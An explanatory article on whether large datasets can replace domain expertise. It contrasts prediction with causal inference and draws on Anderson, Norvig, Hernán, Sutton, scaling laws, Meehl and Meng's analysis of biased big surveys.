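# Whether large datasets make domain expertise unnecessary for prediction and causal inference

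## What does it mean for data to replace expertise?

Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject that a set of data is about, such as a cardiologist's knowledge of the heart or an economist's knowledge of labour markets. It differs from the knowledge of methods that statisticians and programmers have, which applies across subjects. As companies and laboratories collected billions of records and computers became fast enough to search them for patterns, some writers came to think that domain expertise would matter less, or perhaps not at all. Many epidemiologists, economists and other scientists disagree. Much of the disagreement depends on whether the data are used for prediction or causal inference. Prediction means estimating something unknown from things already observed, without changing anything. Causal inference means working out what would happen if somebody changed something.

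### Anderson's claim and Norvig's correction

The best-known statement of the case for data is *The End of Theory* (2008) by Chris Anderson, then editor in chief of the technology magazine *Wired*. Anderson argued that once scientists have petabytes of data (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes), they can stop building models and let algorithms look for patterns. Anderson held up Google as the example to follow. Its engineers ranked web pages by the links pointing to them, without explaining why one page was better than another, and matched advertisements to pages without knowing anything about either. Anderson knew that scientists learn not to infer causes from correlation, the tendency of two things to vary together, but answered that "Correlation is enough." Anderson's example from science was the biologist J. Craig Venter, who sequenced genetic material from the ocean and the air and found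 thousands of unknown species without learning what they looked like or how they lived.

Anderson also quoted Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, as saying that people can increasingly succeed without models. Norvig denied it in *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, writing, "That's a silly statement, I didn't say it, and I disagree with it." When *Wired*'s fact-checkers had asked him beforehand about a similar sentence, he had explained that if a model is going to be wrong anyway, a computer might as well learn one quickly from the data instead of a person deriving one by long thought. Norvig adds that when he met Anderson later that summer and asked about the essay, Anderson answered, "I was going for a reaction."

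In an interview for WNYC Studios' radio segment *Search and Destroy*, Anderson admitted to "a little overstatement for effect" and took back the essay's description of the scientific method as "obsolete". Anderson now described data analysis on this scale as one more way of doing science. Anderson did not take back the sentence about correlation, and expected theory and causes to follow some day. In the meantime, Anderson suggested, the method might allow people "to act in the absence of knowledge". Most of the dispute is about this step from predicting to acting.

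Norvig takes a position between Anderson's essay and its critics. He agrees with Anderson that very large amounts of data change how science works, but not that models disappear. Even predicting a coin flip requires a model. If a coin lands heads 513 times in 1,000 flips, an analyst may predict about a 51 per cent chance of heads next time, but only by assuming that the future will resemble the past and that the price of gold has no influence on the coin. So "replacing expertise with data" can mean two things. Norvig means that a machine fits the model, so an expert does not have to derive it. Anderson promised in his essay that nobody would need a model at all, though he does not seem to have fully believed that.

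### Three tasks and a three-part answer

The Harvard epidemiologist Miguel Hernán, the health-policy researcher John Hsu and the biostatistician Brian Healy wrote the most direct reply, *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (2018). The paper sorts the scientific uses of data into description, prediction and counterfactual prediction, and illustrates each with a question that a researcher might use a database of health records to answer.

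Description summarises some feature of the world, such as how women aged 60 to 80 who have had a stroke fall into groups by their characteristics. Prediction maps inputs to outputs, for example a woman's characteristics to her probability of having a stroke next year. Counterfactual prediction, which includes causal inference, predicts what the world would be like if something were different, such as whether starting a statin (a cholesterol-lowering drug) would reduce the average risk of stroke in women with certain characteristics.

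To answer the prediction question, a researcher needs records of characteristics such as age, blood pressure and diabetes, and of who went on to have a stroke. The statin question compares what would happen to the same women with and without the drug, but each woman will experience only one of the two. Nobody can tell from the software which question an analyst is answering. The paper lists regression, which fits a formula relating an outcome to other variables, as a technique for both.

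Most of Anderson's examples are description or prediction. Page ranking and translation are prediction because they map inputs to outputs, and Venter's catalogue of species is description. None of these examples shows how to treat a stroke. Hernán and colleagues describe an algorithm that predicts which patients with heart failure will die within five years. It may well find that an earlier hospital stay strongly predicts death, but that would not mean doctors should stop admitting such patients.

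Their conclusion has three parts:

- Large amounts of data could make expert knowledge irrelevant for prediction.
- Data could do the same for relatively simple causal questions, the kind that arise in games and in some engineering. The board game Go and the self-driving car are their examples. Known rules or physical laws govern both, so a program can work out what would follow from a move that nobody made.
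- In more complex systems, people need expert causal knowledge both to formulate causal questions and to answer them. That knowledge has to come from what the authors call the parent sciences, the sciences in which the problem arose.

They define a complex system as one whose laws scientists know only in part, where nobody is sure that the records contain everything relevant, and where learning by trial and error is impossible. Their example is the effect of different doses of epoetin, a drug for anaemia, on deaths among patients with kidney disease. Molecular, cellular, personal, social and environmental factors all influence this effect, and nobody understands how those factors fit together. They suspect that the two camps differ mainly because epidemiologists and economists have spent their careers on complex systems, while many computer scientists have spent theirs on systems with known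 rules.

Even for prediction, this account holds that experts become unnecessary only after they have specified what to predict and from which inputs, and have found or produced the data. In the 2018 text, that point comes once researchers have measured the inputs and outputs "in the population of interest". The published version, *A Second Chance to Get Causal Inference Right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2019), replaced those words with "in a particular dataset". The later wording is more cautious, since an algorithm can be accurate on one hospital's records and fail on another hospital's patients.

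### The vocabulary of causes and errors

An *intervention* is an action that sets a variable to some value, regardless of what would otherwise have determined it. A parent intervenes by giving a sick child antibiotics, but not by noticing that children on antibiotics were missing from the park the next day. It would be foolish to withhold the medicine because of that observation. The example comes from Hernán and Robins's textbook *Causal Inference* (2020).

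A *causal effect* is the difference between the outcomes that would follow from two different interventions. In the textbook's story, Zeus receives a heart transplant and dies within five days, and without the transplant he would have lived. Write Y¹ for a patient's outcome with the treatment and Y⁰ for the outcome without it, with 1 standing for death and 0 for survival. For Zeus Y¹ = 1 and Y⁰ = 0, so the transplant had an effect. Hera survives the operation and would also have survived without it, so both her values are 0 and the transplant had none. Since a patient's records can show only one of the two outcomes, researchers usually settle for the average effect in a group:

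Pr(Y¹ = 1) − Pr(Y⁰ = 1)

This is the risk of death if everyone in the group had the treatment, minus the risk if nobody did. What the records contain is something else. With A = 1 for people who in fact had the treatment and A = 0 for those who did not, the records give the association between treatment and death:

Pr(Y = 1 | A = 1) − Pr(Y = 1 | A = 0)

The vertical bar means "among those with". The first formula compares the same people under two treatments, while the second compares two different sets of people.

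A *confounder*, a common cause of treatment and outcome, can make the two formulas give different results. Smokers tend to carry lighters, and smoking causes lung cancer, so people who carry lighters get more lung cancer. Carrying a lighter therefore helps predict a person's risk, but taking lighters away would not prevent cancer. *Adjustment* means comparing treated and untreated people who share the same values of chosen variables. Among nonsmokers, people with and without lighters have the same risk of lung cancer, so the association disappears.

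Adjusting for the wrong variable introduces bias. A *mediator* is a variable through which the treatment works. Aspirin lowers the risk of heart disease by making platelets clump together less. If a researcher looks only at people whose platelets clump little, those who take aspirin and those who don't have the same risk, so the drug appears to have no effect. A *collider* is a variable that two others both cause. Suppose that a certain gene variant and smoking each cause heart disease, and that the variant has no influence on who smokes. The two are unrelated in the whole population, but restricting the study to patients with heart disease creates an association between them. Patients without the variant are more likely to be smokers, since something else must have caused their illness.

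Smoking in the lighter example and platelets in the aspirin example look alike in the records, because in both cases the association vanishes once the researcher holds that variable fixed. *The role of causal reasoning and directed acyclic graphs in multivariable regression*, a recent guide for veterinary researchers, makes the general point that confounders, mediators and colliders differ by their position in the causal structure, not by their statistical behaviour. Researchers draw that structure as a *causal graph*, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. When they leave out an arrow, they are claiming that there is no direct effect.

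Two kinds of error remain, and a larger dataset reduces only one of them. *Sampling error* comes from having a limited number of observations. It is usually measured by the standard error, which for a proportion p estimated from n observations is √(p(1 − p)/n). For Norvig's coin, with 513 heads in 1,000 flips, this is about 1.6 percentage points, and with 100,000 flips in the same proportion it would be about 0.16. *Systematic error*, or bias, comes from how the data were produced or analysed. Ranstam and Cook, in *Risk of bias*, describe a blood-pressure device that reads 4 millimetres of mercury too high on average. Averaging a million of its readings would not remove this error.

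Confounding is a systematic error too. A survey of ten million lighter owners would measure the misleading association very precisely without correcting it. Hernán and Robins point out that the usual confidence interval, the range reported around an estimate to show its uncertainty, reflects only sampling error. As a study grows, the interval therefore narrows and increasingly understates how wrong the estimate may be.

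### Five jobs for an expert

A domain expert can do at least five things for an analysis: pose the question, choose and measure the variables, choose the form of the model, supply the causal structure, and judge whether to trust the result. The dispute over whether data can replace expertise differs from task to task, and people who argue about "expertise" in general often have different tasks in mind. Matthay, Neill and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Causal Research in Epidemiology*, going through the steps of a causal analysis and asking which AI tools might help with them.

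Even without the hypotheses Anderson hoped to dispense with, somebody has to decide what to look for, as Venter did when he chose to sequence the DNA in seawater. Hernán and his co-authors give experts the job of posing the questions for both prediction and causal inference. They want causal questions stated precisely, and their students at Harvard Medical School learn to write a question as the protocol of a real or imaginary experiment that would answer it, specifying which patients, which treatments and what period.

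Expertise is easiest to overlook in measurement. Google's algorithm for diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, counts as a success for learning from data, and its makers did not write rules for reading a retina. But it learned from more than 120,000 images that 54 ophthalmologists had classified. Learning to reproduce the experts' judgement is a kind of replacement, though the algorithm could not have done it without them.

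Data have gone furthest in replacing expertise in choosing the form of a model. In Norvig's example, a programmer can build a spelling corrector from a large body of text without the help of linguists, but has to assume, among other things, that small typing errors are likelier than large ones. The machine-learning researcher Fernando Pereira, quoted at length in *Chris Anderson* on the statistics blog Three-Toed Sloth (2008), objected to Anderson that an algorithm without constraints from scientific theories will only memorise the data. The blog's author agrees, but concedes that only some of what scientists put into their models expresses real knowledge of the subject. Other parts, such as the assumption that a relationship is a straight line, are there because they make the calculation manageable. Large datasets could remove the need for much of this second sort without replacing any expertise.

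Only causal questions require an analyst to supply the causal structure. To predict infant deaths from pregnancy records, an analyst need only make sure that the inputs come before the outcome. To learn how smoking in pregnancy affects infants, the analyst has to know which variables are confounders, and some of them may not be in the records. Hernán and his co-authors hold that in complex systems this knowledge must come from outside the data. There is a mathematical reason why observational data, records of what happened when no researcher assigned the treatments, can leave the causal structure undetermined. Whether the outside source has to be a human expert is a newer question. Hernán is a listed speaker at ISPOR's *The Future of Causal Inference*, a conference session on how large a role AI will play.

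Judging the result is easy to overlook, because in prediction it is nearly automatic. The analyst measures how good the algorithm is on a dataset by comparing its answers with what actually happened and counting the errors. Causal estimates from observational data can't be checked this way, since nobody observed the outcomes under the treatment that people did not get. In Hernán's class, teams of students compete to build the best model after the lessons on prediction, and the most accurate model wins. He holds no such contest after the lessons on causal inference, because teams that know different things about the subject may arrive at different estimates, and often nothing in the data can show which is closest to the truth.

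## How can more data stand in for expert knowledge in prediction?

Suppose a cardiologist believes that 30 per cent of a certain group of patients will return to hospital within a year, but the hospital has no records yet to check this. Once records begin to arrive, a statistician can combine them with the belief by treating the belief as data. If the cardiologist and statistician agree that the belief deserves about as much weight as the records of 100 patients, they pretend to have already seen 100 patients, 30 of whom came back.

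Suppose the true rate is 20 per cent. Of the first 100 real patients about 20 will return, and the estimate becomes

(30 + 20) / (100 + 100) = 25 per cent

After 10,000 real patients, about 2,000 of whom return, it becomes

(30 + 2,000) / (100 + 10,000) ≈ 20.1 per cent

If a belief b, which statisticians call a *prior*, counts as m observations, and a share p of n real cases have the outcome, the estimate is (mb + np) / (m + n). The prior's share of the weight is m / (m + n). When the cardiologist's belief counts as 100 patients, that share is one half after 100 real patients and about 1 per cent after 10,000. The effect of the cardiologist's error therefore shrinks as real cases accumulate, even if nobody discovers the error.

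Accurate knowledge also has less effect on the estimate as records accumulate. Suppose a better cardiologist had believed the rate was 22 per cent, and the hospital gave that belief the same weight. After 100 patients, an estimate that includes the belief will typically miss the true rate by about 2.2 percentage points, while an estimate from the records alone will miss by 4. After 10,000 patients, both will miss by about 0.4, so the hospital gains almost nothing from consulting the cardiologist. Even the mistaken belief of 30 per cent improves the estimate on average until the hospital has seen about 23 patients.

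The records can outweigh the cardiologist's belief only if that belief has a limited weight. A cardiologist who was certain of the 30 per cent would in effect have infinitely many imaginary patients, and no number of real patients could outweigh them. The hospital also needs plenty of real cases for the particular forecast it wants to make. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics have more than a million possible combinations, so if the hospital wants a separate forecast for each one, 10,000 patients will leave almost all of them empty. Forecasts for the empty combinations require an assumption about how the characteristics combine.

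### Why flexible models overtake hand-built ones

That assumption is usually part of the form of the model. Suppose the cardiologist writes a formula in which every extra ten years of age adds the same amount to a patient's risk, and the statistician uses the records only to estimate that amount. With few records the formula helps a lot, because there is only one number to estimate. But if the risk really stays flat until 60 and then climbs steeply, even a million records will only give the statistician a very precise slope for the wrong line. A fixed formula therefore has the same effect as a belief the cardiologist holds with certainty.

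A flexible model makes fewer assumptions about the shape of the relationship between inputs and outcomes. The nearest neighbours method, for example, predicts a patient's risk by averaging the outcomes of the most similar patients on record, so it can follow a curve of any shape. With few records, though, even the nearest neighbours are not very similar to the patient, and the prediction depends heavily on who happens to be on record.

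Choosing a model involves a trade-off between two errors. *Approximation error* is a systematic error caused by a wrong model form, so more records do not reduce it. *Estimation error* is a form of sampling error and shrinks as records accumulate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hand-built formula is wrong for 10 + 50/√n per cent of patients and the flexible model for 2 + 250/√n per cent, where n is the number of records.

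| Records | Hand-built formula | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 27% |
| 625 | 12% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 10.5% | 4.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 10.05% | 2.25% |

The expert's formula is a much better choice with 100 records, but not necessarily with more. Norvig recommends nearest neighbours and similar methods for messy subjects, particularly those involving people, where nobody has an equation like F = ma but the data points lie close together. Some error will remain however many records there are, because patients with identical records sometimes have different outcomes.

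### A billion words

Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, ran an early test of whether more data can stand in for expert knowledge. They wanted to improve a grammar checker at Microsoft Research, and they gave existing methods more text before trying to invent better ones. Learning programs had to choose between words that writers often confuse, such as *then* and *than*, using only the surrounding words. Earlier researchers had used less than a million words of training text. Banko and Brill collected a billion, from news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, and tested the programs on a separate million words from the *Wall Street Journal*.

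The field's best program had seemed close to its limit when trained on one million words, the usual amount, but the programs were still improving at a billion. In a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, Banko and Brill report that the worst program trained on about 20 million words beat the best one trained on a million. One program was little more than a lookup table that picked the word seen most often between the same two neighbours, or used just one neighbour if it had no record of the pair. Trained on 10 million words, this table beat every more sophisticated program trained on only a million.

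The lookup table was among the best programs at a million words and the worst at a billion. It used only the two adjacent words, which probably limited it once the other programs had enough text to use a wider context. Banko and Brill also measured how often one program was right when another was wrong. This fell from 26 per cent at a million words to 16 per cent at a billion. The programs' different built-in assumptions mattered less as the text grew, much as the cardiologist's belief did.

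Banko and Brill then sorted a sample of the errors that one program still made after training on a billion words. In 57 per cent of them, an informative word nearby had never appeared in the training text, so more text might have helped. In another 42 per cent, the nearby words were not enough to determine the right answer, so no amount of text could help a program that looked only at those words, and someone had to give it different inputs.

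The experiment also relied on writers and editors, who had supplied the right answers at no cost by using the words correctly. When Banko and Brill had programs label new text themselves, accuracy in choosing between *then* and *than* rose from 96.2 per cent to 97.2 per cent with about 100 million extra words, then fell to 95.9 per cent with 500 million. A billion words with the correct answers gave 98.8 per cent.

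Eight years later, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, turned results like these into general advice for people who work with language. All three were at Google, which had released counts of word sequences from a trillion words of web text. They thought the size of the text more than made up for its many spelling mistakes and bad grammar. In their experience, simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. The translation systems of the time consisted mostly of huge tables of memorised phrases, and engineers added a general rule only where it did better than memorising, as with dates and numbers. Writing knowledge down by hand was also expensive, and one project spent 10,000 dollars a page encoding part of a chemistry textbook for a computer.

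"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" (Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, 2009) argues that people make only a limited number of distinctions in practice, although the number of possible sentences is infinite. For many tasks, a billion or so examples therefore come close to covering everything that matters. One example is a program by James Hays and Alexei Efros that uses pieces of other photographs to fill the gap left when somebody removes an unwanted car from a picture. The same algorithm gave poor results with thousands of photographs and good results with millions.

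Halevy and his co-authors argued that machine translation and speech recognition succeeded because people translate documents and caption broadcasts every day, which leaves large numbers of worked examples. Tasks such as marking the grammatical structure of sentences had no such supply, so skilled annotators had to produce the examples slowly.

### Sutton's essay and the replies

In *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, and that this always helps at first but eventually holds the programs back while general methods overtake them. His argument is more about computing power than data, but the two are connected because learning from huge datasets is one of the main ways to use huge amounts of computation.

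Besides games, Sutton's main cases are speech and vision. In the 1970s DARPA, the research agency of the US military, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants programmed in knowledge of words, phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) and the human vocal tract. The winners used hidden Markov models, statistical models that treat speech as the output of a sequence of unseen states. Neural networks later did better with even less built-in knowledge. Rogers (2026) quotes a joke by the speech researcher Frederick Jelinek, who said that his recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist. In computer vision, researchers used to design programs around edges, cylinders and other features they thought important. Modern networks learn their features and, according to Sutton, have only convolution (applying the same small filter across the whole image) and a few invariances built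 in.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* within days. In *A Better Lesson*, Brooks points out that convolution is itself human knowledge. Engineers built it into image-recognition networks because an object stays the same wherever it appears in a picture, and a network without it would need vastly more computation to learn this. He also thinks that building and labelling a training set is just as much a way of putting knowledge into the program, so the human work has moved to a different place.

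Brooks is right that the human work moves, though often to different people. People can label photographs of stop signs without expertise in road safety, but labelling photographs of diseased retinas takes ophthalmologists. Convolution builds in knowledge about pictures in general, so the same design works for traffic signs and retinas. Sutton's claim that engineers can do without the specialist's theory of vision holds despite Brooks's objection, but people still need knowledge to label the data and design the model.

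In notes on Sutton's essay, Michael Nielsen points out that Sutton says general methods win "ultimately", which could mean in five years or in a hundred, so the claim gives little help to somebody choosing a method now. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer on lattice field theory, a way of calculating the behaviour of subatomic particles. Cranmer says that ordinary deep learning is almost hopeless on some problems there but works once physicists build in the symmetries of the theory. These problems lie far to the left of the crossing point in the table above.

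Sutton has doubts about large language models, which learn to continue text, even though they look like the best case for his view. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. When Patel suggested that language models could be the starting point for such systems, Sutton agreed that nothing rules this out in principle, but said that in practice researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into it.

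In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Rogers draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. A program can generate unlimited games of Go by playing itself, but people have to write text, and its quality depends on who wrote it and why. Rogers argues that scaling has increased the dependence on human knowledge, and that progress will need better contributions from people as well as better models. So a language model that answers a medical question without a doctor's help still relies on what other doctors have written.

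### How much each extra example is worth

Since 2017, researchers have fitted formulas called scaling laws to describe how fast errors fall as data grow. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained neural networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasingly large subsets of the available data. In all four fields, the error followed a power law: it was proportional to the number of examples raised to a fixed negative exponent.

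The exponent determines how much data it takes to replace expertise. When a statistician estimates the bias of a coin by counting heads, the exponent is −0.5, so four times as many flips halve the error. Hestness and colleagues found exponents between −0.07 and −0.35. For translation it was about −0.13, which means that halving the error takes more than 200 times as much data. Better network designs lowered the whole error curve but did not make it steeper. A new design that cuts translation error by 10 per cent at every dataset size has the same effect as slightly more than doubling the data, however large the dataset becomes. This is knowledge of methods and not of the subject, but unlike the cardiologist's belief, it does not become less useful as the data grows.

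Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did the same for language models on a larger scale. They measured the loss, a score of how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and fitted

L(D) = (D₀ / D)^0.095

where D is the number of tokens in the training text and D₀ is a constant. Each doubling of the text therefore lowers the loss by about 6 per cent. The shape of the network made little difference when its total size stayed the same.

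In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula with separate terms for the size of the model and the amount of text, the "Chinchilla" law. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) gives it as

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and the other letters are constants estimated from more than 400 trained models. The three terms correspond closely to the errors in the table above. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) identifies A/N^α as approximation error, from a model too small to represent the patterns, and B/D^β as estimation error, from too little text. E is the floor that remains. The same work treats any such law as a summary of the range in which somebody measured it, since the slope can differ from one setting to another. Advice based on the laws has changed accordingly. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most extra computation on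 bigger models, and the Chinchilla results then suggested that many models had too little text for their size.

Recent work has qualified the idea that more text is always better. The Chinchilla law assumes that a model sees each token only once, but *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) notes that developers often train on the same text several times, which a scaling law then has to account for. *Scaling Laws Revisited* adds a measure of quality, because a billion good tokens may be worth far more than a billion noisy or redundant ones. This conflicts with the advice of Halevy and colleagues, who were happy with unfiltered web pages. Someone also has to decide which text is good. Kaplan and colleagues relied on the judgement of Reddit users, using web pages linked in posts with a score of at least three.

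The smooth curves also hide how learning differs between individual pieces of text, or tokens. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) tracked the loss on single tokens in more than 110 training runs with up to 300 billion tokens. A model learned many tokens early and progressively fewer later, and the power law came mostly from this spread of learning times. That fits the example of the hospital with a million combinations of characteristics. Data on common cases accumulates quickly and data on rare ones slowly, so predictions improve slowly on average, and expert knowledge stays useful longest for the rare cases.

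### Simple formulas against expert judgement

By the 1950s, psychologists had shown that a formula could beat experts even without a large dataset. Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed 16 to 20 studies that compared trained professionals' forecasts with those of a simple statistical rule, on questions such as who would do well in training or break parole. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the professionals or better.

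In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes found that the rule did not even need carefully chosen weights. One of his examples is graduate admissions at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings of applicants had a correlation of only 0.19 with the ratings that faculty gave the same students years later, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. An equally weighted sum of test scores, earlier grades and the quality of the applicant's college had a correlation of 0.48. When Dawes estimated the weights from part of the records, the correlation on the rest was only 0.38. With so few students, equal weights predicted better than weights learned from the data, as expected from the table above.

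Dawes's explanation was that people are good at choosing which variables matter and knowing in which direction, but bad at combining them. A committee member may give grades more weight in the morning than in the afternoon, while a formula always weights them the same way. Experts still have an important role even where formulas predict better than they do, because someone has to know that grades are worth recording and that high grades are a good sign.

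Meehl also described a case where the professional should overrule the formula. A formula may correctly predict that a certain man goes to the cinema every Friday, but someone who knows he has just broken his leg will make a better prediction. The broken leg is rare and decisive, and nobody thought to include it as an input.

### Can a learner start with no assumptions?

In 1996 the mathematician David Wolpert proved that if every possible pattern in the world is equally likely, all learning algorithms do equally well on average on cases outside their training data. People now call this result the *no-free-lunch theorem*.

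Suppose, for example, that patients differ only in three yes-or-no characteristics, which makes eight kinds of patient, and that patients of the same kind either all return to hospital or all stay out. The hospital has records of six kinds. Each of the other two kinds may or may not return, so there are four possibilities. Any forecast for these two kinds is right about both in one possibility, about one in two possibilities, and about neither in the last. Averaged over the four possibilities, an algorithm does no better than tossing a coin, and a million more records of the first six kinds would not improve that average.

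Algorithms do much better than this in practice because some patterns are more likely than others. Similar patients tend to have similar outcomes, for example, so an algorithm that assumes this will usually predict better. Machine-learning researchers call such built-in assumptions the algorithm's *inductive bias*. Norvig uses an old story to show that even a randomly wired network has them. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky found a student, Sussman, training such a network to play noughts and crosses. Sussman said he had wired it randomly so that it would have no preconceptions. Minsky shut his eyes, and when Sussman asked why, he answered, "So that the room will be empty." The network still had preconceptions, but Sussman didn't know what they were.

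In 2008, Pereira objected to Anderson's argument on the grounds that unconstrained algorithms only memorise the data. He pointed out that the genome-analysis methods Anderson admired depend on statistical models of evolutionary relationships. Yet a year later he, Halevy and Norvig called memorising a good policy for anyone with a lot of training data. The two statements are compatible if new cases are mostly repeats or near-repeats of old ones, as phrases in everyday language are. Even then, predicting the remaining cases requires some assumption. For example, when Banko and Brill's lookup table had no record of a pair of neighbouring words, it tried the word before and then the word after, in an order that people had chosen.

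The theorem proves that a learner needs assumptions, but these need not come from an expert in the subject. Assuming that similar cases turn out similarly takes no knowledge of cardiology, for example, and Hestness and colleagues found that the same general-purpose network designs improved predictably with more data in several quite different domains. Cranmer's work in particle physics shows that general assumptions are sometimes not enough, at least with the data and computers available. How much expertise a prediction needs therefore depends on how well general assumptions fit the subject and how many examples there are to correct them.

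### What has to be in place first

Hernán and colleagues accept most of this for prediction. They say a computer can take over once an analyst has a large dataset of inputs and outputs, an algorithm that connects them, and a way to score the result. If the measurements come from the population of interest, they expect the algorithm to do at least as well as any formula experts could propose, and often "astoundingly better". They would not expect a doctor to improve on the algorithm's predictions by looking at the same records.

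The work of defining and measuring the outcome varies greatly between tasks. A language model predicts the next token, and every page of text supplies hundreds of examples with that outcome already recorded. Predicting which patients will return to hospital takes more preparation. Somebody has to decide whether a planned return counts and how long to follow each patient, and find out whether the hospital would know about admissions elsewhere. An algorithm will predict whatever outcome the records contain, even a badly chosen one.

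Kaplan and colleagues trained their models on pages that Reddit users had shared, then tested them on other text as well, including Wikipedia and books. As the models improved on the shared pages, they improved on the other text by a similar amount, so the extra data helped beyond the population it came from. But the difference between the models' loss on the shared pages and their loss on the other text stayed roughly constant.

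## Why do some very large datasets still predict badly?

The hospital in the last section could rely on its records because they covered the kind of patient whose return it wanted to forecast, new patients behaved like earlier ones, and the recorded characteristics were related to who came back. If any of these conditions fails, a forecast from a million records can be as bad as one from a thousand. Confounding misleads people who ask about causes, but it does not make a forecast less accurate if no one intervenes to change the situation.

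### Records of the wrong people

Even an average, about the simplest prediction a dataset can give, can be badly wrong when the dataset is huge. Xiao-Li Meng (2018) derived an exact formula for this error in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*.

Give every person in a population a number X, for example 1 if they intend to vote for Donald Trump and 0 if they don't. Give everyone a second number R, which is 1 if the dataset includes them and 0 if it does not. The population average of R is then f, the share of the population on record. To get the dataset's average of X, an analyst adds up X for the people on record and divides by how many there are. Dividing the population average of R × X by f gives the same answer, so the error is

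mean(RX) / f − mean(X) = [mean(RX) − mean(R) × mean(X)] / f

Statisticians call the expression in square brackets the covariance of R and X. It is positive if people with high values of X are more likely to be on record. It equals the correlation between R and X, written ρ, multiplied by the standard deviations of both, which measure how widely their values spread. Write σ for the standard deviation of X. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), because R is 1 for a share f of the people and 0 for the rest. Putting these in and simplifying gives

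error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Meng calls ρ the *data defect correlation*. The middle factor shrinks as the dataset covers more of the population and reaches zero when it includes everyone. The formula follows from algebra, so it holds however the data were collected, provided the recorded values are correct.

Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. He guessed, very roughly, that all the polls in the last weeks of the campaign had together reached 1 per cent of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. From a large election survey that he could compare with the actual results, he estimated that ρ was about −0.005 for Trump voters. In a close race σ is about 0.5, so the error is

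−0.005 × √(0.99 / 0.01) × 0.5 ≈ −0.025

The pooled polls would therefore underestimate Trump's support by about 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of 400 people has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), which is also 2.5 points, so the 2.3 million answers are about as accurate as 400 random ones. An analyst who mistook the 2.3 million answers for a random sample would report a margin of error of less than 0.07 points.

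A small difference in response rates can produce a correlation of −0.005. In a tied race, if 1.05 per cent of other voters answer the pollsters but only 0.95 per cent of Trump voters do, Trump's share of the answers is 0.95 / (0.95 + 1.05), or 47.5 per cent. If the pollsters call twice as many people and the two groups respond at 2.1 and 1.9 per cent, his share is still 47.5 per cent. In a random sample of the same population, the correlation would typically be around 0.00007, because only chance would connect a person's vote with being in the sample.

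Size does help when a dataset covers most of the population. A colleague asked Meng whether to trust a 1 per cent survey with a 60 per cent response rate or an administrative dataset covering 80 per cent of the population. The middle factor in the formula is about 12.9 for the survey and 0.5 for the administrative data, so the administrative data give the smaller error unless their ρ is more than about 26 times the survey's. Meng would trust the administrative data at 80 per cent coverage, but is much less sure about a dataset covering half the population. With a ρ of 0.05, records of 115 million American voters, about half the total, would give an estimate no more accurate than a random sample of 400.

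Nobody can calculate ρ from the dataset itself, because everyone in it has R = 1. An analyst needs outside information about who is missing and how they differ from the people on record. Meng suggests using the errors from one election as a guide to the next. The same problem affects forecasts for individuals, because X can be any number attached to a person. If X is the size of a model's error on each person, the formula gives the gap between the model's accuracy on the recorded cases and its accuracy on everyone.

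In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021), Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues used a rare chance to check large surveys against an official count. In early 2021, three online surveys asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was counting first doses.

| Survey | Answers per round | How it found people | Error by mid-May 2021 |
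|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | about 250,000 | Invitations to active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 | Texts and emails to households with known contact details | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | about 1,000 | A panel recruited by post, with tablets for people without internet | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey came closest to the CDC's vaccination figure. Its 95 per cent confidence intervals contained that figure in 10 of 11 rounds, while the Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a chart and never came near it. Bradley and colleagues calculated that by April the Facebook survey estimated the vaccination rate no more accurately than a random sample of fewer than 10 people would. To check whether errors in the CDC's count could explain the gaps, they repeated their analysis with that count off by 5 and 10 per cent.

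Survey researchers already knew that education is related both to answering surveys and to using social media, and this explains part of the error. The Facebook survey's organisers weighted responses by age, gender and state, but not by education or race. Even after weighting, adults with no more than a high school education made up 21 per cent of the sample, compared with 39 per cent of the population. In the Census survey, 39 per cent of people in this education group said they had been vaccinated, compared with 67 per cent of those with postgraduate degrees, so a sample with too few people from the first group will overestimate vaccination.

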